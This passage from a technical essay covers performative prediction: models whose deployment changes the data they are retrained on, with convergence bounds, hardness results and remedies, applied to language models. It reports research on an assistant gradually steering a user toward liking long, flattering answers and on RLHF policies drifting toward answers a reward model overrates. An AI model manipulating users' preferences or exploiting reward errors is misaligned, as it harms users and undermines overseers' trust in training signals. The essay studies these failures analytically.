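$$\lVert\theta_{PO}-\theta_{PS}\rVert\le\frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

The bound follows from comparing the two models on the stable model's data. Let d be the distance between the models. The stable model is the best one for these data, so strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss on them higher by at least γd²/2. Deploying the optimal model changes the data by at most εd, which can lower its loss by at most L_zεd. The optimal model's performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, so this reduction must be at least as large as the extra loss. Therefore γd²/2 is at most L_zεd, and dividing by γd/2 gives the bound.

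For the coin, γ = 2, and L_z is also 2 if θ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The bound is then 0.6, while the true distance is 0.107. So it is correct but loose, and for some problems it is useless. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a problem in which retraining converges to the worst available model. The loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², and the data point z always equals εθ. Substituting gives

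$$PR(\theta)=\left(\tfrac{\gamma}{2}-\varepsilon\beta\right)\theta^2$$

Each retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ, so the models approach 0 whenever ε is below γ/β. But if ε is above γ/(2β), the bracket is negative and the performative risk is highest at 0. When ε is between these two values, the convergence theorem holds, but retraining converges to the model that maximises the performative risk, which the developer wanted to minimise. The distance bound is then larger than the distance from 0 to the farthest available model, so it doesn't exclude any model.

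The same thing can happen in the coin example. Let μ = 0, so the feature has no effect of its own, let ε = 0.8, and restrict θ to between −½ and ½. Retraining converges to θ = 0, a model that predicts 50% for everyone and has a risk of 0.25, the highest of any allowed model. At θ = ½, the model predicts that everyone with x = +1 will have the outcome and that nobody with x = −1 will. These predictions shift the true rates to 90% and 10%, and the risk is 0.10. The reverse prediction, θ = −½, has the same risk.

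### Finding the optimal model

Ordinary training works best on convex losses, where going downhill always leads towards the minimum. Performative risk can fail to be convex even when the loss is, because θ also changes the data. Miller and colleagues therefore add a condition on the distribution map, which they call mixture dominance. For any models θ, θ′ and θ₀, and any α between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta')}[\ell(z;\theta_0)]\le\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta_0)]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta')}[\ell(z;\theta_0)]$$

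Mixture dominance means that deploying a blend of two models produces data that are, on average, no harder to predict than a blend of the data each would produce alone. The coin satisfies this with equality because its probabilities change linearly with θ. Under mixture dominance, the curvature of the performative risk is at least γ − 2εβ, so the risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for convergent retraining. For the coin, γ and β are both 2, and the curvature equals this lower bound, 2 − 4ε.

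The performative risk can be convex however strongly people respond. In the running example, it is a constant plus ½(a + bm − m)², which is convex for every b, including values at which retraining diverges. Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider class of maps in which the model shifts or stretches a fixed distribution in proportion to its parameters. In one of their examples, people's average stays fixed while the spread grows with the model's value. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation equals the model's value, retraining settles at 2, where the average loss, half the squared error, is 2. The optimal model is at 1, where the average loss is 1. Retraining doesn't account for the disagreement that the model causes, because it fits the average of the data, which doesn't change with the spread.

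Convexity helps only if the developer can tell which changes to the model lower the performative risk. The gradient of that risk has two parts. The first is the ordinary gradient on current data, which retraining uses. The second measures how the loss changes because the data change, and computing it requires the distribution map. A developer can estimate the whole gradient by deploying slightly different models and comparing their results, but the number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of parameters.

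Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method that needs far fewer samples than trial and error. The developer first deploys randomly chosen models, records how the data shift and fits a simple distribution map. The developer then uses the map to find the best model without further deployments. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that later methods can also use a fitted map to compute the gradient for other families of distributions. In the credit-scoring simulation with weak responses, the two-stage method needed only a few thousand samples, while trial and error had not fully converged after a million. Developers could not release random language models to the public, so they would have to limit the first stage to small, deliberate variations.

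A mistaken map can lead to a worse model than the stable one. Suppose the coin's developer knows that μ = 0.1 but believes ε is 0.4 instead of 0.3. The calculation then gives θ = 0.5, whose real risk is 0.25, the same as predicting 50% for everyone and worse than the stable model's 0.230. If the developer instead believed ε was 0.2, the risk would be 0.228, still better than the stable model's. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report theoretical results in which a misspecified map outperforms model-free search when data are scarce and the misspecification is small enough.

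A developer can also rule out some models without deploying them. After each deployment, the developer can evaluate any other model on the observed data. The only uncertainty is how far the data would move if that model were deployed, and sensitivity limits this. For example, with the stable coin model deployed, the model θ = 0.5 has a loss of 0.357 on current data. People's response to θ = 0.5 could reduce its loss by at most 0.107, to 0.25, so it would still do worse than the stable model.

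### Whether lower risk is a good enough goal

The case for aiming at optimality can be put as a short argument.

1. A developer should judge a model by its loss in use, not by its loss on old data.
2. People respond to the model, so its loss in use is its performative risk.
3. The loss captures everything that matters about the result.
4. The developer should therefore deploy the model with the lowest performative risk.

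The first two premises are hard to reject. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, who hears only agreement but may still be wrong. The third premise is much less secure. A prediction loss compares predictions with outcomes, so a model that predicts well because it has made people simpler scores the same as one that predicts equally well because it understands them. In the coin example with ε = 0.8, suppose x records which of two schools a pupil attends and the outcome is passing an exam. The schools are equally good. The optimal model nevertheless predicts that all the pupils at one school will pass and all those at the other will fail, and the loss is the same whichever school is predicted to pass.

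Miller and colleagues reply that the objective can include the effect on people. A lender, for example, might add a penalty when the average rate of default moves away from a desired level. They show that the performative risk remains convex with this penalty under their conditions. They also point out that the penalty has no effect on retraining, because it depends on the data and not directly on the model's parameters, so it doesn't change which model fits the current data best. On this view, the objection is to a badly chosen loss, and fixing the loss strengthens the case for optimisation.

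Another reply is that steering requires power. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define performative power as the most a firm can change its participants' data, on average, through its available actions. Under suitable conditions, the firm's gain from steering, over fitting current data, is at most proportional to this power. In a simple model of competition, performative power falls to zero with just two firms offering perfect substitutes, while personalised predictions increase it. This bound limits the concern about steering by a small developer, but not by one whose users have no good alternative. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also report that, when people adapt rationally to a decision rule, the performatively optimal rule maximises a measure of the burden placed on them, under a broad class of assumptions about their behaviour.

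Penalties are harder to choose when the model can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) replaces the fixed reward function in the usual formal model of sequential decisions with a family of reward functions, one for each state that a person's preferences might be in. The same event can then be good by one standard and bad by another. Suppose an assistant gradually turns a user who wanted short, critical answers into one who enjoys long, flattering ones. The assistant has become worse by the user's original preferences but better by the new ones. Judging everything by the original preferences would also count it as a failure when the user changed their mind for good reasons.

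Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment for such settings and find that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. The coin is a small example of this trade-off. Suppose the developer adds a penalty of w times the squared change in people's rate. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the best θ falls from 0.25 at w = 0 to 0.077 at w = 10, and approaches 0 as w grows. A model with θ = 0 has no influence, but it also ignores a feature that helps predict the outcome.

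A developer can limit a model's influence without deciding how heavily to penalize it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes caps on how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in total and at each step, measured against a baseline that depends on context. For a teaching system, the baseline might be a human tutor, since a tutor is supposed to change people. If the coin's developer may shift people's rate by at most 0.05, the best permitted model has θ = 0.167. It predicts 0.667 when the true rate is 0.65, so the cap reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

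Stability is not a neutral choice, because the stable coin model also shifts people's rate, from 0.6 to 0.643. A cap of 0.04 on the shift would rule it out. The stable model is calibrated, since its predictions match the outcomes they help bring about. For a system that people consult for information, calibration may well be worth more than a slightly lower loss. But a developer who simply retrains still changes people without choosing how.

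### Alignment collapse

Taking influence into account leads the coin's developer to exaggerate. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that in post-training, ignoring influence can do the damage instead. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses two models. A reward model learns to predict how people would judge an answer, and the language model, called the policy, learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In iterative RLHF, the developer keeps retraining the reward model on judgements of the policy's latest answers, so the policy influences the reward model's training data.

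Gauthier and colleagues treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters θ, is the leader. The reward model is the follower, and φ*(θ) denotes the parameters that best fit the judgements of that policy's answers. Let J(θ, φ) be the average reward that a policy earns from a reward model, less a penalty for straying from a reference policy. Since φ* depends on θ, the full gradient is

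$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J(\theta,\varphi^*(\theta))=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\left(\frac{d\varphi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial\varphi}$$

Standard RLHF follows only the first term, as if the reward model were fixed. It omits the second, the steering term, which accounts for the policy's effect on the next reward model. Retraining likewise omits the corresponding part of the gradient of the performative risk.

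The omission matters because a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus an error, and training rewards the policy for both, so the policy shifts towards answers that the reward model overrates. Retraining may correct those scores, but by then the policy has shifted to other overrated answers. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse. Training with the steering term would make the policy favour overrated answers less from the start, because it would account for how people's judgements of those answers would soon lower their scores.

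Their correction, foresighted policy optimization, restores an approximate steering term. Computing it exactly would require inverting an enormous matrix. The simpler version adds the following amount to the score R of answer y to prompt x, where U is the answer's true quality:

$$-\big(R_{\varphi}(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_{\varphi}R_{\varphi}(x,y)\rVert^2$$

This lowers the scores of overrated answers and raises those of underrated ones. The adjustment is largest for answers whose own scores would change a lot after training on them. In practice U is unknown, so a "lookahead" version estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If the update lowered an answer's score, the answer was probably overrated.

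Foresight is benign here partly because the approximation counts only an answer's effect on its own score. The exact term covers the answer's effect on the scores of all the policy's answers, so it could favour an answer that led the reward model to overrate others. The setup also assumes that people's standards stay fixed. If the policy could change the raters as well as the reward model, accounting fully for its influence would again reward it for making the raters easier to please.

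In a simulation with a known true utility, standard RLHF at first approached the best action and then drifted away, while the corrected policy converged close to it. The language model test used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, as the policy. In each of 500 rounds, it wrote eight candidate answers to a prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one. Another model then compared how the trained versions answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

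| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences vs standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction vs standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The larger gain overstates what a developer could expect, because that version used the true preferences to choose answers and standard RLHF did not. The lookahead result is the fairer comparison, but it is weak. It comes from a single training run, and its one-sided p-value of 0.029 would double to about 0.057 in a two-sided test. The "human" preferences came from a frozen copy of the same small model, which favoured answers to which it assigned higher probability, so they are a poor substitute for the preferences of people who care about truth.

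Further simulations suggest that collapse also depends on how good the reward model is and how much data it keeps. Replacing its two layers of 32 units with layers of 256 largely removed collapse under standard RLHF. Enlarging its store of recent examples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help, but keeping the full training history let standard RLHF approach the true optimum without a steering correction.

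## Strong influence: divergence, hardness and changes to the training rule

The convergence theorem covers loops in which people respond weakly to the model, meaning |b| < 1 in the running example. If people respond more strongly, ordinary retraining can move the model and the population away from the stable point, and the developer may need a different training rule.

### How retraining diverges

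Let a = 1 and let the first model be 0. If b = 1.5, people move one and a half times as far as the model, and the next models are 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125. The fixed point is 1/(1 − 1.5) = −2, but each retraining multiplies the model's distance from it by 1.5. This is runaway drift, in which successive retrainings move the model farther and farther from its fixed point until some outer limit stops them. A model that started at −3 would drift the other way, to −3.5 and then −4.25. The model at −2 is still performatively stable, but retraining never reaches it from any other starting point.

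At b = −1.5, people react against the model and the fixed point is 0.4. Successive models are 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 and 3.44. They alternate above and below 0.4, and their distance from it also grows by half each round.

In both cases, each retraining removes the error the developer can see and creates a larger one. At b = 1.5, when the model is at 1, the population is at 2.5, so the error is 1.5. The developer retrains the model to 2.5, people move to 4.75, and the error grows to 2.25. The errors at b = −1.5 are the same size. A developer who measured each model's error after people had responded would notice the problem within a few rounds.

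### Limits, cycles and other fixed points

Survey answers, word frequencies and probabilities can't grow for ever. Suppose opinions run from −10 to 10, and people's average stops at the end of the scale when the formula would take it further. At b = 1.5, the model then rises to 10 and stays there, because people's average is 10 too. The limit creates this stable model and another at −10, where the loop ends if it starts below −2. At b = −1.5, the models end up alternating between −10 and 10.

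Probabilities behave similarly. If the model's log-odds for a word go 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125, its probability goes from 50% to 73%, 92%, 99.1% and 99.97%. The log-odds grow without limit, but the probability only approaches 100%. With b = −1.5, the log-odds swing so widely that the probability eventually alternates between nearly 0% and nearly 100% from one round to the next.

The loop can also stop before it reaches a limit, if people respond less to changes in the model when it is far from the middle. Suppose a word has two spellings, and the model uses the first with probability m. One writer in ten ignores the model and picks either spelling with equal probability. Everyone else looks at three passages by the model and copies the majority spelling. The first spelling's share among writers is then 0.05 + 0.9(3m² − 2m³), which has fixed points at about 0.06, 0.5 and 0.94. Near 0.5, a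 small change in m changes the writers' share by 1.35 times as much, so retraining moves the model away from 0.5. Near the other two, the share changes by 0.3 times as much, so retraining converges. A model that starts at 0.52 ends at 0.94, and one that starts at 0.48 ends at 0.06, even though the independent writers have no preference.

Suppose the model has a single bounded parameter and people respond to it continuously. If people always move in the same direction as the model, retraining converges to a fixed point. If they always move against it, retraining either converges or ends up alternating between two values. Longer cycles and irregular movement can occur when there are many parameters, or when people follow the model in one range and resist it in another.

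### Finding a stable model can be hard

A stable model exists under much weaker conditions than retraining needs to find it, but when retraining drifts, no other efficient method is likely to work in general. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1.

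PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. The name stands for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs", after the kind of argument that proves a solution exists. The standard example is a finite network of one-way arrows in which every point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Anyone who starts at a known point with an arrow out but none in, and follows the arrows, must eventually reach a point with no arrow out, which is a solution. But the path may pass through exponentially many points, and nobody knows a general shortcut. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, is PPAD-complete. Most computer scientists think that PPAD-complete problems have no efficient algorithm, though nobody has proved it.

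The proof hides a hard problem inside a population. With half the squared error as the loss, retraining simply copies people's average response. Let T be any continuous rule whose fixed point is hard to find, and suppose people respond to a model θ with

$$g(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta+\lambda\,T(\theta)$$

These people mostly echo the model, but move a small fraction λ of the way towards T(θ). Their response leaves a model unchanged exactly when T does, so finding a stable model solves the hidden problem. If T at most doubles distances, the sensitivity is at most 1 + λ, which we can bring as close to 1 as we like by choosing a small λ. But the smaller λ is, the less people's response depends on T, so the developer has to find the stable model more precisely to solve the hidden problem.

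This trade-off appears in the theorem. If τ is the error the developer will accept, the problem is hard even if εβ/γ is guaranteed to be at most about 1 + 68τ, or 1.007 for τ = 0.0001. It stays hard when people's response is as simple as in the running example, a constant plus a linear term, provided there are many parameters and each must lie between 0 and 1. These limits make the problem hard because some parameters may be stuck at 0 or 1 in the stable model, and the developer has to work out which ones. Without the limits, a developer who knew the response could find the fixed point by solving linear equations.

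A second result is that, in the worst case, a developer who learns about people only by deploying models and retraining needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This result doesn't depend on any assumption about PPAD.

In a thin band around the threshold, ordinary retraining fails but other methods succeed. Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for cases where εβ/γ exceeds 1 by at most an amount of order τ⁴. When εβ/γ is exactly 1, Halpern iteration is enough. It mixes a shrinking share of the first model into every retrained one. At b = −1, where ordinary retraining alternates between 0 and 1, Halpern iteration gives 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, approaching the stable model at 0.5.

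These results concern the worst case and don't mean that most strongly influenced loops are hard. The running example is easy, since solving 1 + 1.5m = m takes one line of algebra. Anagnostides and colleagues built their populations to encode difficult puzzles, and there is no particular reason to think that real writers and readers behave this way. But unless PPAD turns out to be easy, no guarantee of fast convergence to a single stable model can extend far above 1 if it uses only ε, β and γ. A remedy for strong influence must therefore use more information about how people respond, or aim for something other than a single stable model.

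Finding the optimal model can be hard too. In strategic classification, where people alter their features to get a better decision, finding the optimal classifier is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues show that it can be hard even to find a classifier that the developer can't improve by changing the label of one data point.

### Training on earlier data too

One of the simplest remedies is to stop discarding old data. Khorsandi and colleagues study a family of methods they call Affine Risk Minimizers, which train each new model on a weighted combination of the datasets from earlier rounds, with weights that add up to 1. The stable models are the same as under ordinary retraining, so only the path changes. If the developer gives equal weight to the last two datasets, the running example becomes

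$$m_{t+1}=a+b\,\frac{m_t+m_{t-1}}{2}$$

At b = −1.5, models that start at 0 and 1 continue with 0.25, 0.06, 0.77, 0.38, 0.14 and 0.61, and eventually settle at 0.4. Two successive models are often on opposite sides of the fixed point, so averaging the reactions to them cancels part of each swing. At b = 1.5, both models are on the same side, so nothing cancels. The models go 0, 1, 1.75, 3.06 and 4.61, and averaging slows their drift but doesn't stop it. In this example, retraining on the average of two datasets converges for b between −2 and 1.

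Averaging all past datasets makes retraining converge for every b below 1, however negative. Each new dataset then moves the model less than the one before, like a gradient step that shrinks over time. When b is above 1, the models still drift, but very slowly. At b = 1.5, the model is at about 21 after 100 rounds, compared with about 8 × 10¹⁷ under ordinary retraining. Drift this slow may be harmless in practice, since the developer has plenty of time to notice it.

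The general guarantee is weaker than the results in these examples. Khorsandi and colleagues measure shifts in the data with the chi-squared divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to each outcome, and derive a ratio that plays the same role as εβ/γ. Under an extra condition, averaging two datasets raises the limit on that ratio from 1 to about 1.155. The hardness result concerns a different ratio, so the two results don't conflict. Khorsandi and colleagues also prove that no weighting of past datasets shrinks the error faster than a factor of εβ/(2γ) per round for some loops that satisfy the original conditions.

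They tested the idea on a credit-scoring dataset in which rejected applicants replaced some of their features with a fresh random draw, and measured how much deploying a model changed its own loss. Using two datasets instead of one cut this change by nearly half in the early rounds, and some benefit remained after 50 rounds. Extending the history further brought smaller and smaller gains, and using half of it worked about as well as using all of it.

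Time and memory per round grow in proportion to the number of datasets. Old data also delays the response to real change. Suppose b = −1.5 and, after 100 rounds, the independent component rises from 1 to 2, which moves the stable model from 0.4 to 0.8. A developer who averages the two latest datasets covers 90% of the distance to the new stable model in roughly 16 rounds, while one who averages the full history needs about 150.

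### Randomising over past models

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* drops the requirement that the developer settle on one model. The developer keeps the models from all T rounds and picks one at random at each use. This mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that results from using the mixture. The paper's stability guarantee holds for any distribution map, including a discontinuous one.

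It rests on regret, which is the total loss of the deployed models, each measured on the data collected during its deployment, minus the total loss of the best fixed model on the same data. Some learning algorithms keep the average regret close to zero for any sequence of data, even if an opponent chooses each data point after seeing the model. People's responses can't be worse than such an opponent's choices, so the developer doesn't need to assume anything about how people respond. In expectation, picking among the T models at random gives the same average loss as deploying them in turn. So no fixed model can beat this mixture by more than the average regret.

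Retraining on the full history is one such algorithm if the loss is strongly convex. If no gradient is larger than G, the mixture's excess loss over the best fixed model is at most

$$\frac{G^2}{2\gamma}\cdot\frac{\ln T+1}{T}$$

For half the squared error and values between 0 and 1, this is 0.028 after 100 rounds. Gradient descent gives a similar result for losses that are only convex, with a bound that falls as 1/√T.

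In the earlier example of doctors who treat every patient with a predicted risk of at least 50%, retraining on the full history gives the models 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, which approach the optimal prediction of ½. Randomising over the models from ordinary retraining, which alternate between 0 and 1, would not help, because every prediction would still be completely wrong, with a squared error of 1. A constant prediction of ½ would have a squared error of ¼.

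The paper's claim that its result explains why common algorithms "prevent runaway feedback loops" is too strong. Suppose b = 1.5 and the developer can deploy only models between −10 and 10. Full-history retraining drifts up to 10 and stays there, while people's average rises to 16. The best available model for those people is 10, so the mixture satisfies the definition of stability ever more closely, even though the deployed model is stuck at the end of its range and is 6 below the average. Low regret means that no other allowed model would have predicted the resulting data better, which can be true even when the loop has pushed the data to an extreme.

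The guarantee also assumes that people respond to the model they get. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* uses the example of a school system that predicts which students will graduate, where each student responds to the prediction made about them. Chatbot users also read one another's writing, so a population divided among ten models may not behave like the average of ten populations with one model each. The developer could instead deploy one model at a time to everyone, but would then have to keep switching between models.

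Storing and serving many large models would be expensive, and users would get inconsistent answers. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* shows how to find stable mixtures after few deployments, which reduces the cost. It also proves that the developer can turn a stable mixture into a single stable model under the original conditions of weak influence and a well-behaved loss. So the developer needs to randomise only where the older theory gives no guarantee.

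The regret argument extends to any number of developers who influence one another's data. But the stable mixture is then over combinations of models from the same round, so the developers would have to coordinate their random choices. When data depend on the whole history of deployments, the result is weaker still, and guarantees only that no fixed model would have done noticeably better on the full sequence of data that actually arose.

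### Penalising large predictions

Hardt keeps a single model and uses more information about people's response, namely that part of it doesn't depend on the model. This part is the "stable signal", and its size in the running example is a. The developer adds a penalty δm² to the squared error, which makes large predictions costly. When people's average is a + b·m_t, the expected loss of a new model m is a constant plus

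$$(m-a-b\,m_t)^2+\delta m^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + δ)m = a + b·m_t, so the update is

$$m_{t+1}=\frac{a+b\,m_t}{1+\delta}$$

Each round now multiplies the gap between two histories by |b|/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from every starting point if |b| is below 1 + δ. The fixed point is a/(1 + δ − b). With small gradient steps instead of full retraining, convergence only requires b to be below 1 + δ, so negative feedback never prevents it.

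In ordinary machine learning, developers use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise. Here the penalty limits the model's influence, and a large enough δ can make retraining converge no matter how strong the feedback is. The table shows the results for a = 1 and b = 1.5.

| Penalty δ | Model settles at | People's average | Model's error | Rounds to cut the distance a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
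| 0.6 | 10 | 16 | 6 | 72 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 3 |

At δ = 1, the loop settles at 2, but people's average is then 4, so the deployed model is at half the correct value. Under this update, people's average at the fixed point is always 1 + δ times the model's value. Doubling the model's output wouldn't fix this, because a model at 4 would move people's average to 7.

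The error in the table falls towards 1 as the penalty grows, but never below it. A model fixed at 0 has an error of exactly 1 without any retraining. So when b is above 1, the penalised loop converges to a model that predicts people less accurately than one fixed at 0.

Hardt shows that multiplying the penalised loss's stable model by (1 + δ − b)/(1 − b) recovers the stable model of the original loss. The developer needs to know b, which can be worked out from successive models under the theory's assumptions. In this example the factor is −1, so the recovered model is −2. That is the correct fixed point, but deploying it would give people an average opinion of −2 when their independent component is +1. Ordinary retraining would also drift away from it after any error.

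The penalty is much easier to justify when the developer needs only a ranking. Suppose two videos have independent watch times of 1 and 2 minutes, with b = 1.5 and δ = 1 for both. Their scores settle at 2 and 4. Each score is half the video's true watch time (4 and 8 minutes), but the order is right. Even if the worse video starts with a score of 10 and the better one with 0, the order is correct from the seventh round on.

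The correct order depends on the feedback being equally strong for both videos. Suppose the better video has b = 0.5 because its viewers mostly ignore recommendations. Its score then settles at 2/(2 − 0.5) = 1.33, below the worse video's score of 2. Hardt notes that when feedback varies, the fixed point need not be proportional to the signal. In this example the ranking is reversed, because feedback raises scores most for whatever people follow most readily. The same could happen with phrases if users copy some more readily than others.

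*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* describes, in its conclusion, a click that depends 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on the item's quality, and claims that repeated training eventually settles on quality. In the running example's terms, b is 0.9 and the independent component is a tenth of the quality. Because b is below 1, retraining converges exactly to quality without a penalty, though slowly.

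For a language model, the sizes of the predicted probabilities matter as well as their order. Dividing log-odds by 1 + δ is equivalent to raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random. With the values in the second row of the table, the model would use a word 88% of the time in a context where people used it 98% of the time.

### Keeping only the direction

The other remedy in Hardt's paper removes the size of the predictions altogether. We can treat a model's predictions for many items as an arrow with one coordinate per item. After each retraining, the developer rescales the arrow to length 1 before deploying the model. Let u be the arrow of length 1 in the direction of the signal, v the deployed model's arrow, and φ the angle between them. Before rescaling, retraining gives a·u + b·v, where we assume that a is positive and b is not negative.

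This new arrow extends a + b cos φ along u and b sin φ at right angles to it. If r is its length and φ′ its angle from u, a standard identity for half-angles gives

$$\tan\frac{\varphi'}{2}=\frac{\sin\varphi'}{1+\cos\varphi'}=\frac{b\sin\varphi}{r+a+b\cos\varphi}$$

The length r is at least as large as the arrow's extent along v, which is b + a cos φ. The denominator is therefore at least (a + b)(1 + cos φ), and so

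$$\tan\frac{\varphi'}{2}\le\frac{b}{a+b}\,\tan\frac{\varphi}{2}$$

The factor b/(a + b) is below 1 for any positive a, so the model turns towards the signal however strong the feedback is, unless it starts in exactly the opposite direction. With a = 1 and b = 1.5, the factor is 0.6, and a model that starts at a right angle to the signal is within 0.7 degrees of it after ten rounds. With a = 1 and b = 9, the factor is 0.9, and the same model is guaranteed only to be within 38 degrees after ten rounds.

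The developer doesn't have to choose a penalty, but loses all information about size. In the example with b = 1.5, the deployed arrow has length 1 in the end, while people's response has length 2.5. The result also requires people to follow the model. At b = −1.5, a model that points exactly along the signal produces a response of (1 − 1.5)u = −0.5u, which the developer rescales to −u. The next response is 2.5u, which is rescaled to u, and the model keeps reversing direction every round.

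### Whether the independent signal is the right one

Hardt's results require the independent component to differ from zero, but where zero lies depends on the scale. Watch time has a natural zero, but an opinion scale doesn't. Suppose the developer in the example with a = 1, b = 1.5 and δ = 1 penalises distance from −4 instead of distance from 0. The loop then settles at −6 instead of 2. The people, the starting model and the strength of the penalty are the same in both cases, so the outcome moved to the other side of the original fixed point only because the developer chose a different neutral value. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularisation can eliminate the meaningful stable models, and here it replaces the one at −2 with one that depends on the developer's neutral value.

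For a language model, people's usage before the first release would be a sensible neutral value. The penalty in RLHF for straying from a reference policy has a similar form. But such a reference becomes outdated, because language and opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* studies this combination of changes the model causes and changes it doesn't. Hardt's theory allows the signal and the feedback to vary over time. As long as |b| stays below 1 + δ by a fixed margin, the effect of the first model fades. The models then follow the changing signal and may not settle.

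A signal can be independent of the model without being true or desirable. Convergence to the signal sounds like success in Hardt's example, where the signal is video quality, but viewers may also have an independent taste for misleading titles. For a language model, the independent component includes prejudices and common mistakes that people would have without the model. Retraining cannot separate these from knowledge. The penalty also weakens good influence along with bad, so if a model teaches people to spell a word correctly, the penalty reduces that effect.

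## Whether the conditions hold for language models

The convergence theorem assumes that the loss function curves upwards in the model's parameters and that people's response to those parameters is limited. Language models break the first assumption because they are neural networks. The second is hard to check because nobody observes D(θ) directly.

### From weights to predictions

A tiny network shows why strong convexity fails. Suppose a model multiplies its input x by one weight and then by another, so it predicts w₁w₂x, and the right answer is always x. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give perfect predictions, but the weights halfway between them, (0, 0), predict 0 for every input. A convex loss cannot be higher halfway between two minima than at the minima. Larger networks have the same problem, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights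 but none of the predictions.

A penalty on large weights doesn't solve this. If x = 1 and the loss is half the squared error, adding the penalty (p/2)(w₁² + w₂²) makes the loss strongly convex around (0, 0) only if p is above 1. The best weights are then both 0, and the model predicts nothing useful.

In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) avoid the problem by treating the data as a response to the model's predictions. This makes sense because people see a model's output, not its weights. Half the squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, with γ = 1, whatever kind of network makes it. The distance between two models f and f′ becomes the root-mean-square difference between their predictions on the population before any deployment.

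In exchange, they need a stricter form of sensitivity:

$$\chi^2(D(f'),D(f))\le\varepsilon_\chi\,\lVert f-f'\rVert^2$$

The chi-squared divergence on the left adds up, over all outcomes, the squared change in probability divided by the original probability. They also assume that the slope of the loss in the prediction never exceeds M, and that the squared distance between two models on the original population is at most C times their squared distance on any population that a model brings about. Retraining then multiplies the distance between two models by at most

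$$\frac{M\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_\chi}}{\gamma}$$

If this factor is below 1, and any blend of two available models is also available, retraining converges to a single set of predictions. Many different sets of weights may produce those predictions.

Measuring changes in the data by Wasserstein distance would not be enough to guarantee convergence here, because a network can magnify tiny changes. In a counterexample by Mofakhami and colleagues, the model multiplies x by s/ε, where s is between 1 and 3, and the whole population gathers at x = εs. A change in s moves the population only ε times as far. The next model's prediction for these people is its own s multiplied by the previous model's s, and the loss is lowest when that product is 3.75. Retraining from s = 1.5 therefore alternates between 2.5 and 1.5 forever, however small ε is.

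Chi-squared sensitivity is a demanding condition for language. No finite ε_χ satisfies it if one model leads people to write something they would never write under another. It also gives great weight to rare outcomes. If a model's probability for a word and people's use of that word both rise from 50% to 50.9%, ε_χ must be at least 4, but if both rise from 0.1% to 1%, it must be at least about 1,000. The growing use of unusual words that chatbots favour is a change of the second kind.

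Cross-entropy loss also makes the theorem's condition hard to meet. For a choice between two words, the slope of the loss grows without limit as the predicted probability of the word people actually use approaches 0, so M is infinite. If the model never gives either word a probability below 0.1%, M is about 1,000 and γ is about 1. Measuring predictions in log-odds lowers M to about 1, but it also lowers γ to about 0.001, so M/γ is still about 1,000. With a ratio that large, the theorem would cover only populations that barely respond to the model.

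A network of fixed size usually can't reproduce every blend of two other networks' predictions. Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case, using squared error. If the network can approximate people's true average for each input to within κ, retraining brings its predictions to within a distance proportional to κ of the stable ones. The factor that must be below 1 is twice as large as in the stronger result.

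They tested this on loan data with a network of six hidden units. In the simulation, a bank rejects an applicant with probability p₀ plus the predicted risk, which lies between 0 and 1 − p₀. Rejected applicants redraw their easily changed features at random, as in the test by Khorsandi and colleagues. The network version of the factor is 2(1 − p₀)/p₀, which is 0.22 at p₀ = 0.9 and 0.86 at p₀ = 0.7. Retraining converged at both values, including with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units. They also tried p₀ = 0.4 and 0.1, where the theorem does not guarantee convergence.

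The result shows that retraining can converge even when the loss isn't convex in the weights. But the test was designed so that the model had only weak influence. At p₀ = 0.9, the bank rejects even the safest applicants 90% of the time, so the model's predictions can change an applicant's chance of rejection by at most ten percentage points.

### Cross-entropy and the shape of people's response

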